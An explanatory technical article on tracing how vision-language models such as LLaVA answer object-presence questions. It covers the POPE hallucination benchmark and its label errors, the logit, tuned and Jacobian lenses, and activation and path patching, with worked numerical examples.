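# How a vision-language model decides whether an object is in a picture: evidence from the logit lens and activation patching

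## What happens when a model is asked whether an object is in a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Given a photograph and a written question, it generates an answer one word or piece of a word at a time. One of the simplest questions is whether the photograph contains a particular object, for example, "Is there a dog in the image?" The model computes its one-word answer through dozens of layers, and the answer alone doesn't show which layers mattered or what they did.

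Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, trace such an answer with two kinds of methods. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate states into words. Activation patching replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from a different run to check whether the answer changes. Both depend on how the model is built, particularly the order in which it receives the image and the question.

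### From the photograph to the answer position

Much of the tracing work uses LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). LLaVA connects two existing networks, the image encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna, through a small network called the projector. The later version, LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a two-layer projector and an encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels.

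According to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), the model first cuts the picture into 576 patches, a grid of 24 by 24. The encoder turns each patch into a vector. The patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the vector for a patch of a dog's fur may already reflect the whole animal. The projector then converts every vector to the size of Vicuna's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at its input. Liu and colleagues first trained the original projector on about 595,000 captioned pictures, with the encoder and Vicuna frozen, to produce vectors from which Vicuna could reproduce the captions. They then trained the projector and Vicuna together.

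Vicuna therefore receives a single sequence. It begins with a short system message, followed by the 576 image tokens, which are the positions that hold pieces of the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls them prefix tokens because they come before the text. The question tokens follow, spelling out "Is there a dog in the image?" and usually an instruction to answer with a single word or phrase. A short marker then opens the model's turn. The model predicts its first answer word from the last position in the sequence, called the answer position.

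### The residual stream, attention heads and logits

The language model maintains a running vector, called the residual stream, at every position. The vector begins as the word embedding or the converted image patch, and each layer adds to it. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself. The components of each layer read from it and add their outputs back, and each addition persists unless a later component cancels it.

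Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors much shorter than the stream itself. To update position *i*, the head compares the query at *i* with the key at each position *j* that it may read, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

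$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

*d* is the length of the query, and the matrix *W_O* maps the mixture back to the size of the residual stream. Queries and keys determine which positions a head copies information from, and values determine what it copies. A head at the word "dog" whose query matched the keys of dog-like patches would copy information from only those patches. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes one position at a time. MLPs can transform information already at a position, but only attention can move information from the image to the text.

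After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream at the answer position by a matrix with one column for every entry in its vocabulary. The products are the logits, the raw scores from which the model derives its probabilities. For a yes-or-no question the useful quantity is the logit difference, here "Yes" minus "No":

$$\Delta = x \cdot (w_{\mathrm{Yes}} - w_{\mathrm{No}})$$

where *x* is the final residual stream and the *w* are the two columns. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out that this also equals the difference between the two log probabilities. A value of 2 thus makes "Yes" about 7.4 times as probable as "No", and a value below zero favours "No". (Vocabularies contain several spellings of each word, which complicates the measurement somewhat.)

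Since the residual stream is a sum, so is Δ. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with a separate term for every head, every MLP and the original embedding. The terms add up to Δ exactly only if one holds fixed the normalisation step that rescales the vector before the final multiplication. The sum also covers only what components write at the answer position. A head's output at the word "dog" has no term, even if a later head depends entirely on it.

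### Why the image cannot wait for the question

Models like Vicuna generate text from left to right, and a causal mask enforces this order in every attention head. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) describes how the mask works on a joined sequence of image and text. Before the softmax, the mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes that position's weight exactly zero. This applies to image patches too, so a patch can receive information from the system message and earlier patches, but not from anything after it.

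If the image comes before the question, as most developers recommend, the image tokens cannot depend on the question. Changing "dog" to "cat" in the question leaves all 576 image vectors the same in every layer. (*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured how they shift when the question comes first.) The words "Is there a" cannot depend on the object's name either, because they come before it. The first position with access to both the image and the object's name is the word "dog" itself, followed by the rest of the question, the formatting instruction and the answer position. The architecture does not determine which of these positions the model uses to check the image for the object. The answer position might take information directly from the image, or from question tokens that have already taken it in.

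What has to happen there is a comparison. Take one photograph that contains only a dog and another that contains only a cat:

| | "Is there a dog?" | "Is there a cat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | Yes | No |
| Photograph of a cat | No | Yes |

A model that answers correctly must have some component that combines information about the object asked about with information about the object in the picture. If the image and the question each contributed to Δ independently, the two "Yes" cells would have the same total Δ as the two "No" cells, because each pair contains both photographs and both questions once. But correct answers require a positive Δ in both "Yes" cells and a negative Δ in both "No" cells, so the totals must differ. Attention can combine the two pieces of information, since its weights come from the product of a query and a key, and so can an MLP once both have reached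 its position. Evidence that the image tokens encode "dog" would show that the model has recognised the animal, but would not explain how the model compares it with the object asked about.

Some VLMs, such as Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision, keep the image vectors outside the sequence and add cross-attention layers, in which text positions supply the queries and image vectors supply the keys and values. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier design of this kind, Flamingo's gated cross-attention, as an alternative to their own projector. In these models, the comparison must still take place at text positions, but the language model has no image tokens for a researcher to read or patch.

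### Why presence questions suit tracing

A presence question is easier to trace than a caption because the whole decision falls in the first word of the answer. In a caption, each word depends on the words before it, and the researcher must first find where the model named an object. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, therefore examine only the first prediction step for short answers, comparing the correct word with the incorrect ones. For captions, they need a judgement on each object word before they can start.

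Presence questions also have known answers, at least where annotators have listed the objects in a picture, and they make contrast pairs easy to build. One can keep the photograph and change "dog" to "cat", or keep the question and change the photograph. If each object word is a single token, the two sequences have the same length and every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The pairs also help correct for the bias towards "Yes" that some models show whatever is in the picture. If the bias adds the same amount to Δ in both runs, subtracting one Δ from the other removes it.

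### Object hallucination and the POPE benchmark

Object hallucination occurs when a VLM states that an absent object is present. Researchers usually used to measure it with CHAIR, which counts the absent objects named in a model's captions. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that this measure is sensitive to the wording of the request. LLaVA named an absent object in 32.7% of its captions when asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description", which also produced longer captions.

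Their replacement is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks "Is there a ⟨object⟩ in the image?" and counts the answers. The standard version takes 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators marked objects of 80 kinds. Each photograph gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so a set has 1,500 questions of each sort. The "yes" questions are the same throughout. Three versions of the benchmark differ in how they pick the absent objects:

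- The random split draws them at random.
- The popular split takes the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection and missing from this photograph.
- The adversarial split takes absent objects that most often accompany the ones present, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop.

The two harder splits are based on which objects models hallucinate in captions. In four of the models that Li and colleagues tested, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common kinds in COCO, and objects that often appear with those in the picture were similarly over-represented. The effect also appeared in yes-or-no questions, where the accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best model tested, fell from 88.7% on the random split to 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one.

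Because the questions are evenly split between "Yes" and "No" answers, a model that hardly uses the picture scores close to 50%. The original LLaVA answered "Yes" to between 95% and 99% of the questions and scored barely above 50%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of yes-or-no questions in its training data, and LLaVA-1.5, which was also trained on short-answer data, does much better. They report F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 on the three splits for the 7-billion-parameter version. F1 combines the share of "Yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that receive a "Yes". Qian and colleagues obtained 83.7, 82.4 and 80.0 with the same model, so a gap of a few points between two papers may not reflect a real difference between models.

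Li and colleagues also argue that POPE is stable, since four wordings of the question changed LLaVA's F1 by less than two points. This is limited evidence, because LLaVA's four scores lay between 66.7 and 68.7, and a model that always says "Yes" scores 66.7 under any wording. Their comparison with captions is more persuasive. MiniGPT-4 mentioned 1,034 objects in its captions and answered "Yes" to 961 of them when asked, while only 5 of the 1,445 objects it denied appeared in a caption. The yes-or-no answer seems to draw on much the same information as free description, at least in the two models they checked.

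### Errors in the labels

POPE takes its correct answers from the COCO annotations, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people re-examined all 500 photographs and agreed on a label for every question. Of the original "Yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "No" labels. Most of the wrong "Yes" labels come from look-alikes, such as a scooter marked as a motorcycle or parsley marked as broccoli. The wrong "No" labels tend to involve objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass. Many ambiguous cases depend on how the object is defined. For example, COCO's annotators did not agree on whether a teddy bear is a bear.

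After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B drops from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1, and Ovis2-4B rises from third to first. On the random split, most models have nearly twice as many false "Yes" answers as before, because their answers had matched incorrect labels. But the corrected set is no longer balanced. Without the ambiguous questions, the random split has 1,159 questions with the answer "Yes" and 1,615 with "No", so its accuracy figures need careful interpretation.

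A wrong label does more damage in tracing than in scoring, where the model only loses a point. If a researcher measures the logit difference as correct minus incorrect, a wrong label reverses its sign, and a component that helps the model reach the right answer will look like a cause of error. The risk is greatest in studies that collect a model's mistakes and search for their origin. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a system that can answer some questions after a single view of the image, and counts 234 such answers as wrong under the original POPE labels. The corrected labels make 137 of them right and discard 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56. A weaker model makes more real mistakes, so wrong labels will account for a smaller share of its apparent errors. In the test by Qian and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gave about 450 wrong answers on the random split, and wrong labels could account for at most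 about 145 of these, or up to a third, not counting the ambiguous questions.

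## How the logit lens reads a model's intermediate layers

A language model converts its residual stream into word scores only after the last layer. But the stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so a researcher can apply the same conversion at an earlier layer and see which words score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* and called it the logit lens.

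### The procedure

Choose a layer *ℓ* and a position in the sequence. Take the residual stream *h_ℓ* at that point, apply the model's final normalisation, and multiply by the unembedding matrix *W_U*, whose columns are the word vectors that produce the logits:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U, \qquad \mathrm{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{r(h)}, \qquad r(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}$$

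Here *r(h)* is the root mean square of the vector's *n* entries, and γ is a list of learned gains, one for each entry. (GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean.) The result is a score for every word in the vocabulary. For a presence question one can keep just two of the scores and follow their difference through the layers:

$$\Delta_\ell = d \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell), \qquad d = w_{\mathrm{Yes}} - w_{\mathrm{No}}$$

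Δ_ℓ is the model's actual logit difference after the last layer and a hypothetical one after any earlier layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the real logits come from *h_ℓ* plus everything the later layers add, and that the logit lens sets those additions to zero. For example, a reading after layer 12 shows what the model would output if layers 13 onwards added nothing.

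Such a reading makes sense only if the intermediate layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the unembedding matrix would then return nonsense for every layer except the last. According to *interpreting GPT*, two features of transformers discourage this. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

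In GPT-2, the readings mostly made sense. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, but the guesses often came close to the final prediction well before the last of the 48 layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top candidate was "oreceptor" at one stage and "oregressive" in later layers. In another test, the text repeated a phrase ending in "plasma". The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word became the top candidate only in the very last layers, apparently because the model kept the information at the earlier position and retrieved it late. In a VLM, a flat Δ curve at the answer position might likewise mean only that the information is still somewhere else.

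### Image tokens, the answer position and single heads

At an image token, the lens ranks vocabulary words by how strongly the patch's vector predicts them, so one can check whether "dog" ranks highly where the dog is. A raw rank is hard to judge because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and several spellings of each word. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) therefore take the best rank among the target word's spellings and calculate the share of competing words that rank below it. They apply this measure to colours, materials and shapes as well as objects.

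Training doesn't require image tokens to be readable in this way, though. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes caption training in which the loss covers only the words of the caption, so the model never has to predict a word at an image patch. The lens suits the answer position better, because the model does have to produce "Yes" or "No" there, and Δ_ℓ tracks the same quantity that decides the answer.

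One can also apply the lens to a single attention head's output alone. This is called direct logit attribution, and it measures how far the head's output pushes the answer towards one word. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) credits the method to Elhage and colleagues and to Wang and colleagues (2022). A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so the head's score can be split by source position, as the same paper does. In a VLM, this would show how much of a head's push towards "Yes" came from each image patch.

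### Splitting the logit difference into contributions

The sum that Ferrando and colleagues write out for Δ has one term *c* for the embedding and for each head and MLP. With the final residual stream *h_L* and its normalisation written in, it becomes

$$\Delta = \sum_c \frac{d \cdot (\gamma \odot c)}{r(h_L)}$$

The normalisation has to stay fixed because *r(h_L)* depends on all the terms at once. The usual choice is its value when the model ran, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains. All the contributions within a run then share one divisor, which affects their size but not their sign or order. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that anything that raises every logit equally cancels in the difference.

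The contributions often oppose each other. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the method to a single word that the prompt has told the model not to use. When the model obeyed, the MLP in layer 27 still added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit, and attention in that layer subtracted 1.2. When the model disobeyed, the MLP added 12.4 and attention subtracted 0.8. A single head may also raise or lower a score depending on its input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that places digits in a grid, and reports a head that lowers a digit's score when the digit is already in a column and raises it when the digit is missing.

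### A worked example

Consider a model with four layers and a residual stream of three numbers, answering "Is there a dog in the image?" about a photograph of a dog. All gains are 1, and there is no normalisation inside the layers. The word vectors are

$$w_{\mathrm{Yes}} = (1, 1, 0), \qquad w_{\mathrm{No}} = (-1, 1, 0), \qquad d = (2, 0, 0)$$

The first coordinate favours "Yes" over "No", the second raises both, and neither word's vector picks up the third. At the answer position, the layers write as follows:

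| Step | Written | Stream afterwards | *r* | Lens reading Δ_ℓ | Contribution to final Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 2.00 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, a head | (0, 0, 4) | (1, −1, 5) | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Layer 2, the MLP | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 5) | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Layer 3, head A | (10, 0, 0) | (11, 1, 5) | 7 | 3.14 | 4.0 |
| Layer 4, head B | (−4, 0, 0) | (7, 1, 5) | 5 | 2.80 | −1.6 |

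The model answers "Yes", giving it about 16 times the probability of "No". Head A pushes towards "Yes" and head B pushes against it. The last column adds up to 2.8.

The two measures disagree in several places. After layer 1, the lens reading falls from 2 to 0.67, although the layer wrote nothing along *d*. The layer made the vector longer, so the normalisation shrank everything else in it. Head B contributes −1.6, but the reading drops by only 0.34 because the head also shortens the vector. The change in the curve from one layer to the next therefore does not equal that layer's contribution.

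Suppose that head A's output is always twice the third coordinate (here, 2 × 5 = 10), while head B always writes −4. The head in layer 1 has a direct contribution of zero, but head A's output depends on what that head wrote. Without the layer 1 head, the third coordinate stays at 1 and head A writes only 2. The final stream is (−1, 1, 1), Δ is −2, and the model answers "No". So neither the lens for "Yes" and "No" nor direct attribution reveals the component that brought in the decisive evidence.

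### Where the readings go wrong

In the example, the lens misses the evidence because the model stores it in a coordinate that isn't used to score the output words. Belrose and colleagues found signs of a similar mismatch in real models. The statistics of the residual stream differ more between layers that are further apart, and they often change sharply at the end of the model. In BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, the lens often ranked the input word first in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample text.

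The lens can also favour certain words whatever the input. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average word distribution from the lens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A single curve therefore can't rule out that an early lean towards "Yes" comes from the lens. A contrast pair helps with this, as it does with a model's own bias towards "Yes".

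Normalisation is the easiest of these faults to isolate. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from every GPT-2 model with only a small increase in prediction loss. In the resulting models, direct attribution gives a component's exact direct effect, but it still leaves out what later components do with the output. A later head may amplify or cancel that output, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that cancellation can even give the score the wrong sign. The same paper describes MLPs as the harder problem because they can turn an output with no visible link to the answer into one that favours it, which no linear reading would show in advance.

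The logit lens is also limited by the model's vocabulary. A concept may take several tokens to name, or have no name at all, and the vector may encode it in a direction that matches no single word. Krojer and colleagues tested how much this matters for image tokens in 15 VLMs. They showed GPT-5 the picture with the patch marked, along with the top five words, and asked whether any of them fitted. By this standard, the logit lens made 24% of image tokens interpretable on average. When they instead compared each vector with the vectors of words in full sentences, taken from several layers of the language model, the share rose to 68%. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators, so the gap is probably real. The absence of "dog" from the top words at a patch is therefore weak evidence that the model has failed to encode the dog.

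The words that do appear can also be misleading. In pictures containing written text, the lens sometimes returned a word likely to follow the written one, such as "potato" for a patch that showed the word "couch". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the lens returned punctuation and articles at patches even in layers 26 to 28. After the paper's method removed a component shared with text, the lens returned object words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

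### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues respond to the mismatch between layers by learning a correction for each one:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{lens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix *A_ℓ* can rotate or stretch the vector, and *b_ℓ* approximates what the later layers add on average. Training adjusts both so that the result matches the model's final word distribution as closely as possible, even when the model's output is wrong. The model's own weights don't change.

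In the worked example, a tuned lens after layer 1 could learn to add twice the third coordinate to the first and then add the constant (−4, 2, 0). It would turn (1, −1, 5) into (7, 1, 5), the exact final stream, and give Δ = 2.8 two layers before head A writes anything. This forecast of the answer is correct, but it does not mean that the model had already expressed "Yes" in its output vocabulary.

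The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens on ordinary text, with far less bias. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions that most influenced the tuned lens's predictions and found that these tended to influence the model's predictions too. They transferred a lens from LLaMA to Vicuna 13B with little loss, which is encouraging for LLaVA because its language model is Vicuna. These results may not extend to image tokens, since Krojer and colleagues found that a tuned lens did not improve the readings there.

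The tuned lens's main weakness is that it can use anything that helps predict the model's final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that, on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, it tends to show the answer instead of that step. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant *b_ℓ*, which is the same for every input. If a tuned lens were fitted on presence questions for a model that mostly says "Yes", the constant alone could produce a "Yes" at an early layer, before any information from the image had arrived.

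### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a correction based on what a change in the vector does to later layers. If one nudges the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, the final stream shifts at that position and possibly at later ones. For small nudges the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes this shift. The Jacobian lens averages it over positions and over a thousand text sequences:

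$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{Jlens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{lens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Setting *J_ℓ* to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The worked example has a single position, and its Jacobian after layer 1 includes head A's dependence on the third coordinate. This Jacobian turns (1, −1, 5) into (11, −1, 5), for a Δ of 3.14. Head B's contribution of −4 is missing because it is constant, so its derivative is zero. The reading describes the effects this vector tends to have and omits contributions that occur regardless of it.

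Because the average includes later positions, a word can score highly if the model may say it later. This suits question and image tokens, where the immediate next word matters little. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens recovered the concept more often than the other two lenses, though only modestly more often than the logit lens on two of the sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next word, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as an advantage. On questions that needed several steps, removing its directions disturbed the output about twice as much as removing those of the other lenses.

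These results come from Anthropic's own large models and may not carry over to small ones. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the Jacobian lens did in all 11 layers tested, first with the Jacobian averaged over 30 sequences and then over 150. Gurnee and colleagues expected the Jacobian lens to be weak at predicting outputs, but in GPT-2 it also did worse on a task chosen to favour it. The small sample may not explain this, because ten sequences were enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform the other lenses in Sonnet 4.5.

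The method assumes that an average, linear effect is a fair summary of what later layers do. This is doubtful far from the output, and readings in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 were mostly noise. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a variant, the R-Lens, which changes how the derivatives accumulate and reads early layers more cleanly. For a VLM there is a further assumption if the averaging uses only text, namely that vectors from image patches affect later layers in much the same way as vectors from words. (*Reading into VLM hallucinations using the Jacobian lens* has tried the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B.)

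### Why reading "dog" does not give the verdict

When the image comes before the question, even a perfect lens for "dog" would give the same reading at an image token whether the question was about a dog or a cat.

At a text position both the photograph and the question can affect the reading. Say that a photograph of a dog raises the "dog" score by 3, and a question about a dog raises it by 2:

| | "Is there a dog?" | "Is there a cat?" |
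|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 5 (Yes) | 3 (No) |
| Photograph of a cat | 2 (No) | 0 (Yes) |

The highest and lowest "dog" scores both go with "Yes", so no threshold separates the answers. Adding a "cat" score built the same way doesn't help, because neither score measures whether the photograph matches the question. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats the residual stream as a bag of concepts. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it can't show how the model connects them.

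"Yes" minus "No" at the answer position comes closer, but it measures the reply, which depends on how the question is worded. If the question were "Is the dog missing from the image?", the same finding that the dog is present would lead to "No". A model might first represent a match between question and picture in a direction that doesn't correspond to any word, like the third coordinate in the worked example, and convert it into "Yes" several layers later. The rise in Δ_ℓ would then show where the model makes this conversion, not where it compares the question with the picture. Locating the comparison requires changing the internal states and checking whether the answer changes.

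## How activation patching and path patching test for causes

Activation patching replaces a state in the model with the corresponding state from a run with a different photograph or question, then reruns the rest of the model. The input stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the copied state. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

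### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs. In the clean run, the model answers the original question and the researcher stores its internal states. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes part of the input, and the answer changes. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but the researcher replaces one state with its stored value from the clean run. All later computations that depend on this state then use the clean value.

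As a made-up case, let the clean input be a photograph of a dog with the question "Is there a dog in the image?" The corrupted input keeps the question and shows a cat. The measure is the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect one's, where "correct" always refers to the clean input, so it equals "Yes" minus "No" in all three runs. Say that it is +3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. (The model is right to prefer "No" there, since the picture now shows a cat.) Restoring the output of one attention head raises it to +1. The head's indirect effect is

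$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\mathrm{patched}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{corrupted}} = 1 - (-1) = 2$$

and the normalised effect divides this by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{patched}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{clean}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{corrupted}}} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

The head's clean output recovers half of the gap. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, while a head that pushes the model away from the correct answer gets a negative value. The effect is called "indirect" because the input influences the answer through the head. Normalising makes different pairs of inputs comparable, but the result is unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, because a trivial change can then count as a full recovery.

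Probability is a riskier measure than logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, the correct word had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. As a result, probability failed to detect one of two heads known to work against the answer, while logit difference detected both.

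The logit difference can also give credit to a patch that only damages the model. If a patch left the model indifferent between "Yes" and "No", it would raise the example's logit difference from −1 to 0, a normalised effect of 0.25, even if it carried no information about the dog. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the two answers separately, which would show whether "Yes" rose or "No" merely fell.

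Researchers usually repeat the patched run for many states, starting with the whole residual stream at a layer and position, then patching single heads and MLPs. The number of runs grows quickly in a VLM. Patching every image token separately at each layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 would take 576 × 32 = 18,432 runs for a single pair of inputs. To reduce the number of runs, researchers can patch image tokens in groups or use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it relies on a linear approximation.

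Some studies patch several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with summing the effects of single layers in GPT-2 XL and found that patching the layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher. Layers may have an effect together that none of them has alone, so a strong effect from patching layers 14 to 18 is not evidence about layer 16 in particular.

### Restoring a clean state or inserting a corrupted one

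So far the patch has put a clean state into a corrupted run, which tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. The reverse patch, noising, puts a corrupted state into the clean run and tests whether the clean state was necessary. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, normalise the reverse effect like this:

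$$\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{patched}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{corrupted}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

Here 0 means that the patch left the answer unchanged, and 1 means that the patch lowered it all the way to its corrupted value. If inserting the corrupted output of the same head takes the example from +3 to −1, the normalised effect is 1, so the head is necessary for the entire gap, though sufficient for only half of it.

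The two tests can disagree completely. Imagine an MLP that raises "Yes" only if one head supplies evidence of fur and another supplies evidence of a muzzle. Restoring either head in the corrupted run does nothing, because the other piece of evidence is still missing, whereas corrupting either head in the clean run is enough to lose the "Yes". If the MLP needed only one of the two pieces, the results would be reversed. Restoring either head would bring back "Yes", and corrupting just one would have no effect. (Backup components, which take over when another component fails, produce the second pattern.)

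A null result therefore does not show that the restored state lacks relevant information. In the case of fur and muzzle, the restored state held half of that information, but the output did not change. This is a counterexample to the claim in *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining these methods to non-experts, that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

A large effect can also be uninformative, especially late in the model. The residual stream at the answer position after the last layer fully determines the first answer word, so restoring it always closes the whole gap. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, the restored state already reflects the clean versions of everything before it. The patch therefore shows that the information is present at that position, but not which components put it there.

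### Path patching

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream that depends on the patched component. The head in the example might write evidence for "Yes" straight into the final residual stream, or its output might matter only because a later head uses it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate such cases. Path patching lets the changed output of one component, the sender, reach only chosen later components, the receivers.

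The method uses an original input, whose run the researcher wants to alter, and a new input, which supplies the changed output. It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the new input and store the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original input and store the output of every head.
3. Run the original input again, but give the sender its output from the first pass and freeze every other head at its value from the second. MLPs and normalisation steps compute as usual. Record what the receiver would now take as its input.
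4. Run the original input once more with the sender back to normal. Give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the third pass blocks any route from the sender to the receiver that goes through another head. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the answer, which still includes influence through MLPs because Wang and colleagues let these recompute. If the receiver is a later head, the result is the sender's effect through that head. The receiver can also be just the head's query, key or value, which separates changes in where the head attends from changes in what it copies.

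We can extend the numerical example by calling the patched head A and adding a later head B, which reads A's output and a second signal from the image. A contributes 0.5 directly to the logit difference when its output is clean, and nothing otherwise. B contributes 3.5 when both its inputs are clean, 1.5 when only A's output is clean, and 0 when A's output is corrupted. All other components together contribute −1 in every run, and there is no final normalisation.

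| Run | From A | From B | From the rest | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Corrupted, A restored everywhere | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, A restored only on the path to the output | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Corrupted, A restored only on the path to B | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The direct effect is 0.5 and the effect mediated by B is 1.5, which add up to the total of 2, so A works mostly through B. Corrupting A in the clean run removes 0.5 directly and 3.5 through B, which explains why A is fully necessary but only half sufficient. In a real model the two parts may not add up exactly, because of the final normalisation and any MLPs that respond to both heads.

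Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, it should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The original inputs were these sentences, and the new inputs replaced the names with three unrelated ones. With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them attend to "Mary" and copy the name, while two others make it less likely. Wang and colleagues then made the queries of the three copying heads the receivers and found four earlier heads that reduce the copying heads' attention to "John". They repeated the step on those four heads and eventually identified a circuit of 26 heads.

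The same backward search can be applied to a presence question. If some head copies the word "dog" to the answer position, that head can be the sender, and the query of a later head at that position can be the receiver. A large effect would mean that the word influences where the later head attends in the photograph. Ordinary patching of the first head could not show this, because its output might also affect the answer through other paths.

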